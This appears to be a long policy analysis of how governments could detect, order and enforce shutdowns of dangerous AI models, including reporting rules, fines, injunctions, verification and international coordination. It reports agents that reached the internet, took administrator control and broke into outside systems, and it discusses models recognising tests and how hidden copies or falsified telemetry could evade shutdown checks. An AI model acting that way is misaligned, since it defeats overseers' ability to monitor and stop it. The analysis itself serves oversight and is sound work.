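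Senator Mark Warner wants developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the National Security Agency before release. Compulsory access would be an improvement, since a company with something to hide could not decline. But a pre-release requirement would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen and want transparency laws to cover models before anyone outside the company can use them. SB 53 makes a small start by requiring large developers to send California periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers submit the summaries through the confidential channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they still write both the assessments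 and the summaries themselves.

Independent experts can see more, but usually on the company's terms. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that their review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the discovery in July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They could therefore learn a lot about why the agents acted as they did, but very little about whether the company should have stopped them sooner. Congress has also struggled to get information. Representative Greg Casar complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for.

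Even testers with full access have to deal with models that recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have become far more capable since. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes for real use and never in those it recognises as tests. Over 300 test runs, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run if the model recognised none of them, but only a 26% chance if it recognised 90%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety, though any misbehaviour that testers do see is still good evidence of danger. Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company would help more than another few hundred tests.

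### Getting the warning out of the building

Governments could ask for those records live. A complete feed would swamp them, because a detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million would still produce 1,000 false alerts from a billion runs. The feed would also attract spies. A short list of events that a developer must report immediately would be more manageable. Two obvious candidates are a model reaching the internet without permission and a model gaining administrator control of a company system. Under that rule, the government would have received a call about the first in May and about the second by early July. Most calls would lead only to a conversation, and both sides should expect that. Otherwise, companies will start arguing about definitions before they report anything.

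OpenAI's email to Australia went unread for a day and a half, and the news took another week to reach the people who coordinate a national response. A secure channel with a named person at each end would cost very little. It would have saved at most nine of the 92 days in that case, but nine days would be far too long in an emergency that moved as fast as the Hugging Face intrusion.

Audits are slower and serve a different purpose. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed independent organisations would assess a very large developer's governance and risk monitoring. An auditor who visits once a year won't catch an escape in progress, but could check how staff handled a sample of old alerts and whether those who dismissed them had the information and authority to act on them.

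An inspector based at the company could do some of this on the day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and a handful of frontier developers would need far fewer. But the inspector might well have agreed with OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June that the run could continue. People who share an office with a company's engineers tend to pick up their assumptions, so a regulator would have to rotate its inspectors and ensure they don't need the company's permission to ring the official who can order a halt.

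## Enforcing an order against an operator that refuses

An official who orders a shutdown still needs somebody to switch the machines off. In June 2026 Anthropic complied within hours, although it disputed the evidence, so the US government has not yet had to force a large developer to stop a model. Most of the tools it could use are slow, and the right one depends on why the operator hasn't complied.

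### Why an operator might not comply

- It may openly refuse, because it thinks the order is unlawful or too expensive to obey.
- It may go to court and keep the model running until a judge rules.
- It may obey in part, for example by closing the public service while its own staff go on using the model, and hide the rest.
- It may be unable to comply because its shutdown mechanism is broken or an intruder has locked it out. It may also be unable to comply narrowly, as when Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not pick out foreigners.
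- It may be beyond the government's reach, because it is abroad, is a thief running stolen weights, or is part of the government itself.

Threats can persuade an operator that refuses, litigates or cheats to comply. They don't help when an operator is unable to comply and needs engineers instead, and they do little against a thief whom officials can't find.

The American military is a difficult case because it runs its own copies of commercial models. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Nor can the company directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. A shutdown order addressed to Anthropic would therefore leave those copies running. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the Pentagon itself, because it earns no revenue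 from the model, and the homeland security secretary cannot give the defence secretary orders. Only the president could order both to stop, and in wartime the Pentagon would have a serious argument for an exemption.

### How quickly each tool works

The table lists the tools roughly from mildest to most forceful. The times are estimates, counted from the moment an operator fails to comply.

| Tool | Who must act | Time before it has much effect | Main weakness |
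|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Homeland security secretary, if the AI Kill Switch Act passes | Weeks or months | The richest developers could afford it |
| Injunction, then contempt | Government lawyers and a judge | Hours or days for the injunction, days or weeks for contempt | The judge may not be persuaded |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors and a court | Months or years for a conviction | Punishment comes too late to stop the model |
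| Entry and seizure | Police or other officials | Hours, if the law allows it | Copies may be running at other sites |
| Cutting off suppliers | Cloud and network companies | Minutes or hours once they agree | The operator may move elsewhere |
| Cutting power | Power company | Seconds to hours once it agrees | Backup generators, and probably no fast, lawful route in the US |

### Whether a developer could pay the fine and continue

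Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model, after running costs, could pay the maximum fine and still make a profit.

The fine is weakest against the companies with the most revenue, whose models are most likely to need stopping. It would ruin a company that only just met the Act's revenue threshold, which works out at about $1.4 million a day, but it would take only 40% of the revenue from a model that earned $50 million a day. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion from all its products in 2025, or about $36 million a day.

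Delay weakens the fine further. Under the US House text, the secretary can impose it only after reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The fine could presumably cover past days, but the company might not pay anything for months. If its lawyers gave it an even chance of overturning the fine, the expected cost would fall to $10 million a day, and defying the order could be profitable if the model earned more than $3.65 billion a year.

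The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty report, but a broken off switch is also a technical defect, so a company could run a dangerous model for a month during repairs and owe nothing. Congress could exclude emergency orders from this rule. It could also set the fine at perhaps twice the model's daily revenue, so that no company could profit by paying it. Basing the fine only on a percentage of turnover isn't enough. The EU's maximum fine for the provider of a general-purpose model is normally 3% of annual worldwide turnover. For a company with $13 billion of turnover, that is less than 20 days of fines under the American bill.

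### Judges, prosecutors and officials at the door

The homeland security secretary could also refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge to order the company to stop. The attorney general could do this even before a violation began, and a judge can issue a temporary order the same day. The secretary can give a shutdown order alone, but enforcing it this way would require the agreement of both the attorney general and a judge.

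A company that disobeys a judge's order is in contempt of court. The judge can keep raising the fines until the company complies, or jail the executives responsible. In November 1946 John L. Lewis, the head of the United Mine Workers, ignored a temporary order against a national coal strike. About two weeks later, a judge fined the union $3.5 million, and Lewis called off the strike within days. The Supreme Court later reduced the fine but confirmed that the union had to obey the order while challenging it. Contempt therefore works well against a large organisation that expects to keep doing business in the country, if a delay of two weeks is safe.

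Criminal liability differs from a fine because a company can't serve a prison sentence for its executives. An engineer who would let an employer risk a fine might refuse to keep a model running if it meant getting a criminal record. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no criminal penalty for defying an order and no power to seize anything.

Britain's proposed last-resort clause, which the government has rejected, would go further. Alex Sobel's version, proposed in the UK Parliament, would let regulations authorise officials to "close premises" and "turn off systems". They would need only a reasonable belief that an offence was happening, had happened or might be about to happen. Written notice would follow as soon as reasonably practicable, whereas the American fine requires notice first. The clause doesn't mention entering a building, but it would allow any other action necessary to control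 the risk, which would presumably include entry.

Officials might not be able to use this power against an operator that had met the clause's duties to prepare for a shutdown and then refused to switch off. The offence consists of breaking those duties, so the operator might not have committed it. To close this gap, the regulations would also need to make disobeying a shutdown direction an offence.

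American agents can already search premises and seize computers with a warrant, and in 2021 the FBI used warrants to remove malicious code from hundreds of private servers without first asking their owners. But a judge must find probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime or something used in one, and a model's strange behavior may not meet that test.

### The TikTok ban

Congress has also tried penalising the companies that a service relies on. In April 2024 it gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the video app's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting TikTok or risk a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). For 170 million users, the maximum penalty was $850 billion, or about 116 years of the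 AI Kill Switch Act's daily fine.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Rozenshtein (2025) describes the aftermath in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*. When the ban took effect on 19 January, Apple and Google suspended TikTok from their app stores, the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai withdrew their services, and TikTok went offline. That evening, Oracle and Akamai restored it, reportedly after Donald Trump's campaign assured them that they would face no liability. Trump took office the next day and suspended enforcement for 75 days. Apple and Google had restored the app by 13 February.

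The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, Trump instead repeatedly promised not to enforce the law. In April 2025 his attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to the suppliers that they had broken no law. The letters, in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), "irrevocably" gave up any claims against Apple and Google, but those to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft contained no such promise. A later executive order approved a plan for selling TikTok's American operations, Global Trade Alert reports.

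Ruinous penalties on suppliers can stop a service quickly. TikTok went offline before the government had fined anybody, even though the outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to its successor. A handful of suppliers acted because they could not risk $850 billion in penalties for one customer. A similar penalty on cloud providers might stop an AI developer that was willing to pay its own fines. But TikTok's suppliers had nine months to prepare, and they knew exactly which app the law covered. In an emergency, cloud providers might have an hour, and a penalty that large would push them to cut off harmless customers too.

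A shutdown also depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. A promise not to enforce the TikTok ban was enough to bring the app's hosting back within a day. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone could have forced the government to act, because courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law and the TikTok law gave private parties no right to sue. Congress could create such a right in an AI law, though a developer might then use it to keep a rival's model switched off.

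Non-enforcement also gave the president power over the suppliers. Rozenshtein points out that the president could change his mind at any time and expose them to enormous penalties. An article in Lawfare called their reliance on his promises "a remarkably risky bet", since a future administration might enforce the law. Cloud companies that kept a forbidden AI model running on a president's word would be in the same position.

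### Free speech, and the two Anthropic rulings

An operator that openly refuses will probably argue that the order violates its constitutional rights. Free speech is an obvious defence because courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, the blocking of speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government cited national security. A developer could argue that shutting down a model similarly blocks its answers before it gives them.

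The government would reply that the order was meant to stop conduct, such as a model breaking into computers, regardless of what the model had written. The TikTok ruling would help the government. The Court assumed that free-speech protection applied but upheld the law because its main purpose was to keep Americans' data from China, not to suppress anyone's views. An order based on the content of a model's answers would be harder to defend.

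A company could also claim that the order was punishment for criticising the government. Anthropic made this claim against both of the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designations, and two courts reached opposite conclusions.

In August, Lin found unlawful retaliation. She noted that officials had threatened to compel Anthropic's services a few days before labelling the company a danger, and kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. On 25 September, two of three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation. In their opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), they stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and given it a contract worth up to $200 million, and had acted only after the company refused to let it use Claude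 for all lawful purposes.

Both courts may be partly right. Anthropic's refusal probably set off the dispute, but the broadest measure Lin reviewed barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, which looks much more like punishment than a purchasing decision. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Its ruling would give limited support to a shutdown order, because a government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from serving everyone else. An official ordering a shutdown would be wise to document the danger and the evidence first, and to avoid insulting the company on social media.

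The appeals court's reading of the supply chain law creates a separate problem. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" in the statute to mean declining to grant or allow, whatever the motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

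On the majority's reading, a developer might be a supply chain risk simply because it could switch off the Pentagon's copy of its model. This was the Pentagon's main fear in its memorandum against Anthropic, though the fear turned out to be mistaken. Yet the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Unless Congress settled which rule applies to military copies, developers would have a reason to sell the Pentagon models they can't stop.

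### Due process and compensation

Due process normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before seriously harming its legal interests. Lin ruled that the Pentagon had no urgent reason to skip this step. The Pentagon had also made a factual mistake about whether Anthropic could disable deployed models, which the company could easily have corrected if asked. The appeals court was satisfied with prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards.

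The two rulings differ less on real emergencies. Lin accepted that the government may act first when a warning would defeat the purpose, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's assets before the group can move them. A model that might copy its weights elsewhere during a hearing seems comparable. The statute before the appeals court also allows officials to delay notice for an urgent national security reason, but requires them to give it as soon as practicable afterwards. A shutdown law with similar wording would probably survive a court challenge if officials could show why the particular case was urgent.

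An operator could also demand compensation, because the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay for private property taken for public use. In 1951 the Supreme Court awarded compensation to the owner of a coal mine that the government had seized and run during the Second World War. In 1958 it ruled that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines closed under a 1942 order, because the government had not taken possession of them. The War Production Board had issued that order, which closed most American gold mines, to free miners and equipment for more urgent war work. An order to switch off a data centre looks more like closing the gold mines than seizing the coal mine, but that would change if the government occupied the building and used its computers.

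A claim for compensation wouldn't normally delay a halt, because the court could decide it after the halt. Compensating operators for mistaken halts would give them less reason to resist. But the cost of compensation for a mistaken halt of the whole industry could be enormous, and fear of that cost might make an official wait too long to order a halt.

### Refusing while the case goes on

Challenging an order doesn't automatically suspend it. Anthropic asked the appeals court for an emergency suspension on 11 March, and the court refused four weeks later. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer challenging a shutdown would probably face a similar comparison,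 though judges might give more weight to the harm a society-wide halt would also do to hospitals and banks.

Even on a fast schedule, the court took 200 days to decide after the filing. A company that defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act for that long would risk $4 billion in fines, but a model earning $50 million a day would bring in $10 billion in that time. An injunction backed by contempt penalties would therefore be essential against the most profitable developers.

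The Anthropic litigation is unsettled. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

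### Checking that the machines have stopped

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an order, and the secretary would then have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. If the company stayed silent, the secretary would have no duty to verify, but could still open an investigation and demand documents. It would be safer to start the checks a fixed time after the order, whether or not the company had replied.

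An audit compares the company's records of its machines, jobs and customers with what should have stopped. It takes days or weeks and can reveal a forgotten contract with a second cloud provider, but it may miss anything the company left out of its records. Telemetry, the data that machines send about their own activity, is available within seconds. However, the operator controls the software that sends it, and an intruder or a misbehaving model might falsify it. A network company's traffic records would provide a separate check, although they would not show work that stayed inside the building.

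Inspectors can see whether machines are on, but they need technical help to find out what the machines are doing, and they can't be everywhere. Random visits are better at catching a large hidden operation than a single surviving copy. If an operator has 50 sites and inspectors visit ten at random, an operator secretly running the model at one site has an 80% chance of escaping detection. If it is running the model at five, the chance falls to about 31%.

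Power readings have a similar weakness. A training run that uses a large share of a data centre's chips should show up clearly on the electricity meter. But if a site normally draws 100 megawatts and its demand varies by 1%, a megawatt of use could be hidden by that variation. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt could run about a hundred of them, enough to serve many copies of a model. Power readings also can't distinguish AI from other computing, and the power company's meter may miss electricity that the site generates itself.

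Employees could help fill these gaps. If 20 of them knew about a hidden copy, and each had the same 3% chance of telling officials as in the earlier example, there would be a 46% chance of the copy being exposed. That is more than twice the chance that ten random inspections would find a copy hidden at one of 50 sites. A shutdown order could include a confidential number for staff to call and protect anyone who used it.

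## Stopping AI across several countries

A large model may be developed in one country, run on servers in several and have users almost everywhere. In the earlier example, a US company's model runs on servers in the United States, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, and each government could stop only part of it. Inspectors can count machines only in countries where the government lets them in.

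### Home state, host state and users' state

The United States is the developer's home state, so it can give orders to the people who hold the weights and the passwords, which can be enough to cut off every customer. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline worldwide the same evening it was ordered to by letter. But such an order works through the developer, so it achieves little if the developer has lost control of some copies.

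A host state can act without the developer's help. If its law allows, it can send officials to the building or have local companies cut the network or the power. The Emirates could do this even if the developer and the US government both objected.

A country that has neither a model's developer nor its servers can still tell its hospitals and banks to stop using the model, or tell the developer to stop serving the country's residents. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek a similar order in January 2025, after DeepSeek argued that European law did not apply to it. Both companies kept their models running in other countries.

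| Government | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | Order the developer to stop the model or withdraw it from customers | Stop copies abroad that the developer doesn't control |
| Host state | Shut down the servers on its territory | Stop the other sites |
| Users' state | Stop local organisations from using the model | Stop the model from running, or from attacking local networks from abroad |

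If the developer cooperates, an American order could stop all three sites. Otherwise, all three host states have to act, because the model can keep running at any remaining site. If each state independently had an 80% chance of acting in time, there would be only about a 51% chance that all three did.

The governments could also give conflicting orders. Washington might want the model off while the Emirates told the local cloud company to keep the hospitals' service running. The company would probably obey the government that could arrest its staff. An agreement made beforehand could require each host state to freeze the servers for a few hours at the home state's request, then decide for itself whether to keep them frozen. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that the United States and Britain have both joined, is a partial precedent. Each member must have a contact point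 that answers at any hour, and members can ask each other to preserve computer data quickly, but the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to switch off a server.

### Laws that reach abroad

A country may pass laws about what foreign companies do abroad, but it can't normally send officials to enforce them there without the other country's consent. An international court drew this distinction in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. For example, Britain could fine an American developer, but its inspectors couldn't enter a data centre in Virginia without US consent.

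The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Britain's October 2026 amendment would also apply to foreign developers. Smith explains that the cyber bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses the model. She adds that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models.

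That dependence limits what British ministers can demand. A developer that earns 3% of its revenue in Britain would lose at most that 3% by leaving, while British customers would lose the model altogether. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, similarly told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The United States has much more leverage, because so many foreign companies depend on its chips and cloud services.

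Britain may also limit which countries it can warn. According to Telecompaper, the government's October proposals would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If that limit applied in an emergency, British officials could share their evidence with the United States but not with the United Arab Emirates, where some of the servers are.

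### Britain's reason for refusing a kill switch

The Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch in September because blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you".

The argument against one country stopping alone is a good one when applied to a race to build more powerful systems. If the danger comes from a model that an American company is training in Texas, closing every data centre in Britain would barely slow the model's development. Britain would suffer all the disruption from its shutdown and get almost none of the benefit.

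The argument is much weaker if a model is attacking from servers in Britain. Britain would then be the host state, and its government might be the only one able to stop the machines if the developer can't. Shutting them down would end that part of the attack, even if the same model kept running harmlessly in other countries. Britain may also have a legal duty to act. After mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Governments disagree about how far that duty extends to cyberattacks, but a minister who knew about the attack and had no power to stop it would be in a difficult position.

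A ban within Britain would only partly protect it against an AI attack from abroad. Banning the model in British hospitals would remove any agents already working inside their systems, but it wouldn't keep out an agent breaking in from a foreign server.

The Cabinet Office's reasoning could also prevent any shutdown if every government adopted it. Suppose five countries each host a fifth of the copies of a dangerous model. Each could truthfully say that halting its own share would leave 80% running, and if all five declined to act for that reason, every copy would stay on.

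The British government wants countries to act together. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree urgently that humans must always retain control over AI systems. To take part in a joint halt, Britain would need a reliable way to switch off the servers on its own territory. Ministers could argue that the Civil Contingencies Act may already provide one, though nobody has tried using the Act on a data centre.

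### Whether countries would halt together

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to halt their most advanced AI work. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

The first table assumes that continuing carries no risk of disaster. Both countries would rather stop together than run an expensive race, but each would most like to continue while the other stops.

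| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B halts, country A gets 4 points by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. So A continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt doesn't solve it because each country gains by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than 1 point for continuing would solve it if the other country could detect the violation.

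Now suppose that if either country continues, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with a payoff of −20. If A continues alone, its average payoff falls from 4 to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. The other cells change in the same way, except for the joint halt, which carries no risk.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | −2, 1.6 |
| A continues | 1.6, −2 | −1.1, −1.1 |

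A now does better by halting if it is sure that B will halt too, but by continuing if B is going to continue, because the danger exists anyway and halting would only make A fall behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each country needs confidence that the other will halt. With these numbers, A should halt if it thinks there is at least a 39% chance that B will. If the halt were short enough to halve how far A could fall behind by stopping alone, a 24% chance would be enough.

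The first situation turns into the second once the chance of disaster passes about 4%, because continuing alone is then worth less than a joint halt. This assumes that a second country adds no danger by continuing too. If each country's work carried a separate risk, a country would do better to halt, even alone, once each risk passed about 5%. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether a joint halt is possible because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 10%.

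Public appeals for restraint are poor evidence of whether countries face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games each country gains if the other halts. Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. A government that saw the choice as a stag hunt should be willing to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres in return for access to the other side's. It should also slow its own developers on learning that its rival had really stopped. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would use that chance to get ahead. The two sides could test which game they are in fairly cheaply by each halting one large training run for two days, with inspectors present.

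The closest evidence comes from companies. Anthropic slowed down only after its own incidents, not when OpenAI paused. That might mean seeing the danger firsthand matters more than seeing a rival stop. Governments may behave differently because, unlike companies, they have armies and intelligence services.

### International bodies that might decide

An international body could make one decision for all these governments to follow. Existing bodies tend to have either binding powers that a few countries can block, or freedom to act but no power to compel anyone.

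The UN Security Council has the strongest powers. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can require every member state to interrupt communications with a country, including "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". If it found a threat to peace, it could plausibly order states to cut off a dangerous data centre. A resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The Council can act quickly, as it did when it condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. But the United States and China are permanent members, so either could block a halt to its own developers' models.

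The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency after consulting the affected country and a committee of experts, neither of which can veto the decision. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, although nine of the fifteen committee members who expressed a view were against it. A declaration leads only to recommendations, which expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. Many governments closed their borders in early 2020 against the WHO's advice, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

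A similar official for AI could still be useful in a stag hunt. After a public declaration, every government would know that the others had received the same warning, which might give each enough confidence to halt. The declaration would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a better model for verifying an AI shutdown than for ordering one. Its inspectors verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they can't close a plant. They report to a board of 35 countries, which can find a country in breach and refer it to the Security Council. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, a delay that would be much too long in an AI emergency. Inspectors of AI sites would also have a harder job, because a chip looks the same whether it is used to predict the weather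 or train a dangerous model.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted an AI treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in facilities that inspectors could check. People could keep using safe existing models.

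This would be a standing halt to advanced training, so nobody would have to recognise an emergency first. If a model already in use began attacking networks, the halt would not by itself stop it, but governments would know where most of the large computers were. The paper acknowledges that better training methods could make the limits less effective and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

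| Body | Who decides | Who can block a halt | What the decision obliges states to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen members | Any of the five permanent members | Carry it out |
| World Health Organization | The director-general | Nobody, but any state can ignore the advice | Nothing |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | A board of 35 countries, on inspectors' evidence | Any permanent member, once the case reaches the Security Council | Admit inspectors; a halt needs the Security Council |
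| Draft superintelligence treaty | Governments, in advance, by joining | In practice the United States or China, by staying out | Ban large training runs and admit monitors |

In an emergency, it may work best if one official can issue a warning alone, as at the World Health Organization, and national governments have already promised to respond with a short halt. No government would have to give an international body control over its computers, but the arrangement would fail if an important host state broke its promise.

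### Chips that several governments control

Governments that don't trust each other's promises might prefer to build a shared shutdown mechanism into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that would check how the chips were used and enforce agreed rules without revealing their owners' data. Several governments could then each hold a share of the key that authorises a halt, using the threshold signatures described earlier.

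If AI chips stop only when the United States and China both sign an order, either country can veto a shutdown and keep a dangerous model running. If the chips run only while both countries keep signing renewals, either can shut down the other's AI by not signing. A government might do that during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan, even without an AI emergency.

Adding countries makes this less extreme. If three of five had to sign each renewal, no country could halt the chips alone, but any three could do so by refusing to sign. The hard part would be choosing the five. China would be unlikely to accept a group that included the United States and two close allies, because those three could shut down Chinese data centres without its consent. Requiring at least one country from each side to agree to a halt would protect China, but it would again let either side veto one.

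A country could also lose its key, as the cryptographers' trustee did, or two rival governments could claim it after a coup. If any three of five signatures were enough, one missing key would not stop the chips. Month-long renewals would give countries time to replace a lost key. But the governments would also need a separate stop order that worked immediately, or a dangerous model could keep running until its renewal expired.

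The scheme would not cover older chips, and every government would have to trust that the designer of the new ones had not built in a backdoor. China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 show how hard that trust would be to establish. A host state could also take chips apart on its own territory, with as much time and equipment as it wanted, so the scheme would still need inspectors to check for tampering. Countries that accepted these conditions would already have agreed to most of what makes an ordinary treaty difficult.

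### Halting a rival by sabotage

A country could also try to stop another's AI without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Ideally, the expectation of sabotage would deter every country from seeking dominance, so no sabotage would be needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain their threats in advance and build data centres away from cities.

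In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage could supply the missing penalty for continuing, without requiring an international body or trust. But a country must know what its rival is doing before it can punish it, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could easily miss a breakthrough or imagine one. A better training method may leave nothing visible to satellites. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who studies AI policy, doubts that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does, partly because AI advances gradually and offers no obvious moment to strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence doesn't require perfectly clear red lines.

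Past cases suggest that sabotage can at best delay a program. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer with copies of its work in several places might recover faster.

Sabotage also lets any one country impose a halt, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each of four rivals had an independent 10% chance of mistaking an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, there would be a 34% chance that at least one attacked by mistake. Bombing a data centre may start a war, whereas an erroneous legal order can be withdrawn the next morning. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a way to stop a model.

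An accident could look like sabotage. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered it, so they would need a quick way to ask Washington.

### The planned channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to create such a channel. In New York in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two rivals could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology.

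China was slower to confirm the details. On 24 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to an emergency hotline, as Bessent had said. Spokesman Guo Jiakun referred the question to the department responsible, the Chinese business news service 第一财经 reported in *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Two days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, due to meet in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

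*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcement as promising a channel for "SI incidents", meaning superintelligence, and the Chinese State Council's as promising one for "AI incidents". The difference may matter less than it seems, because President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Still, officials should settle which incidents count before one happens.

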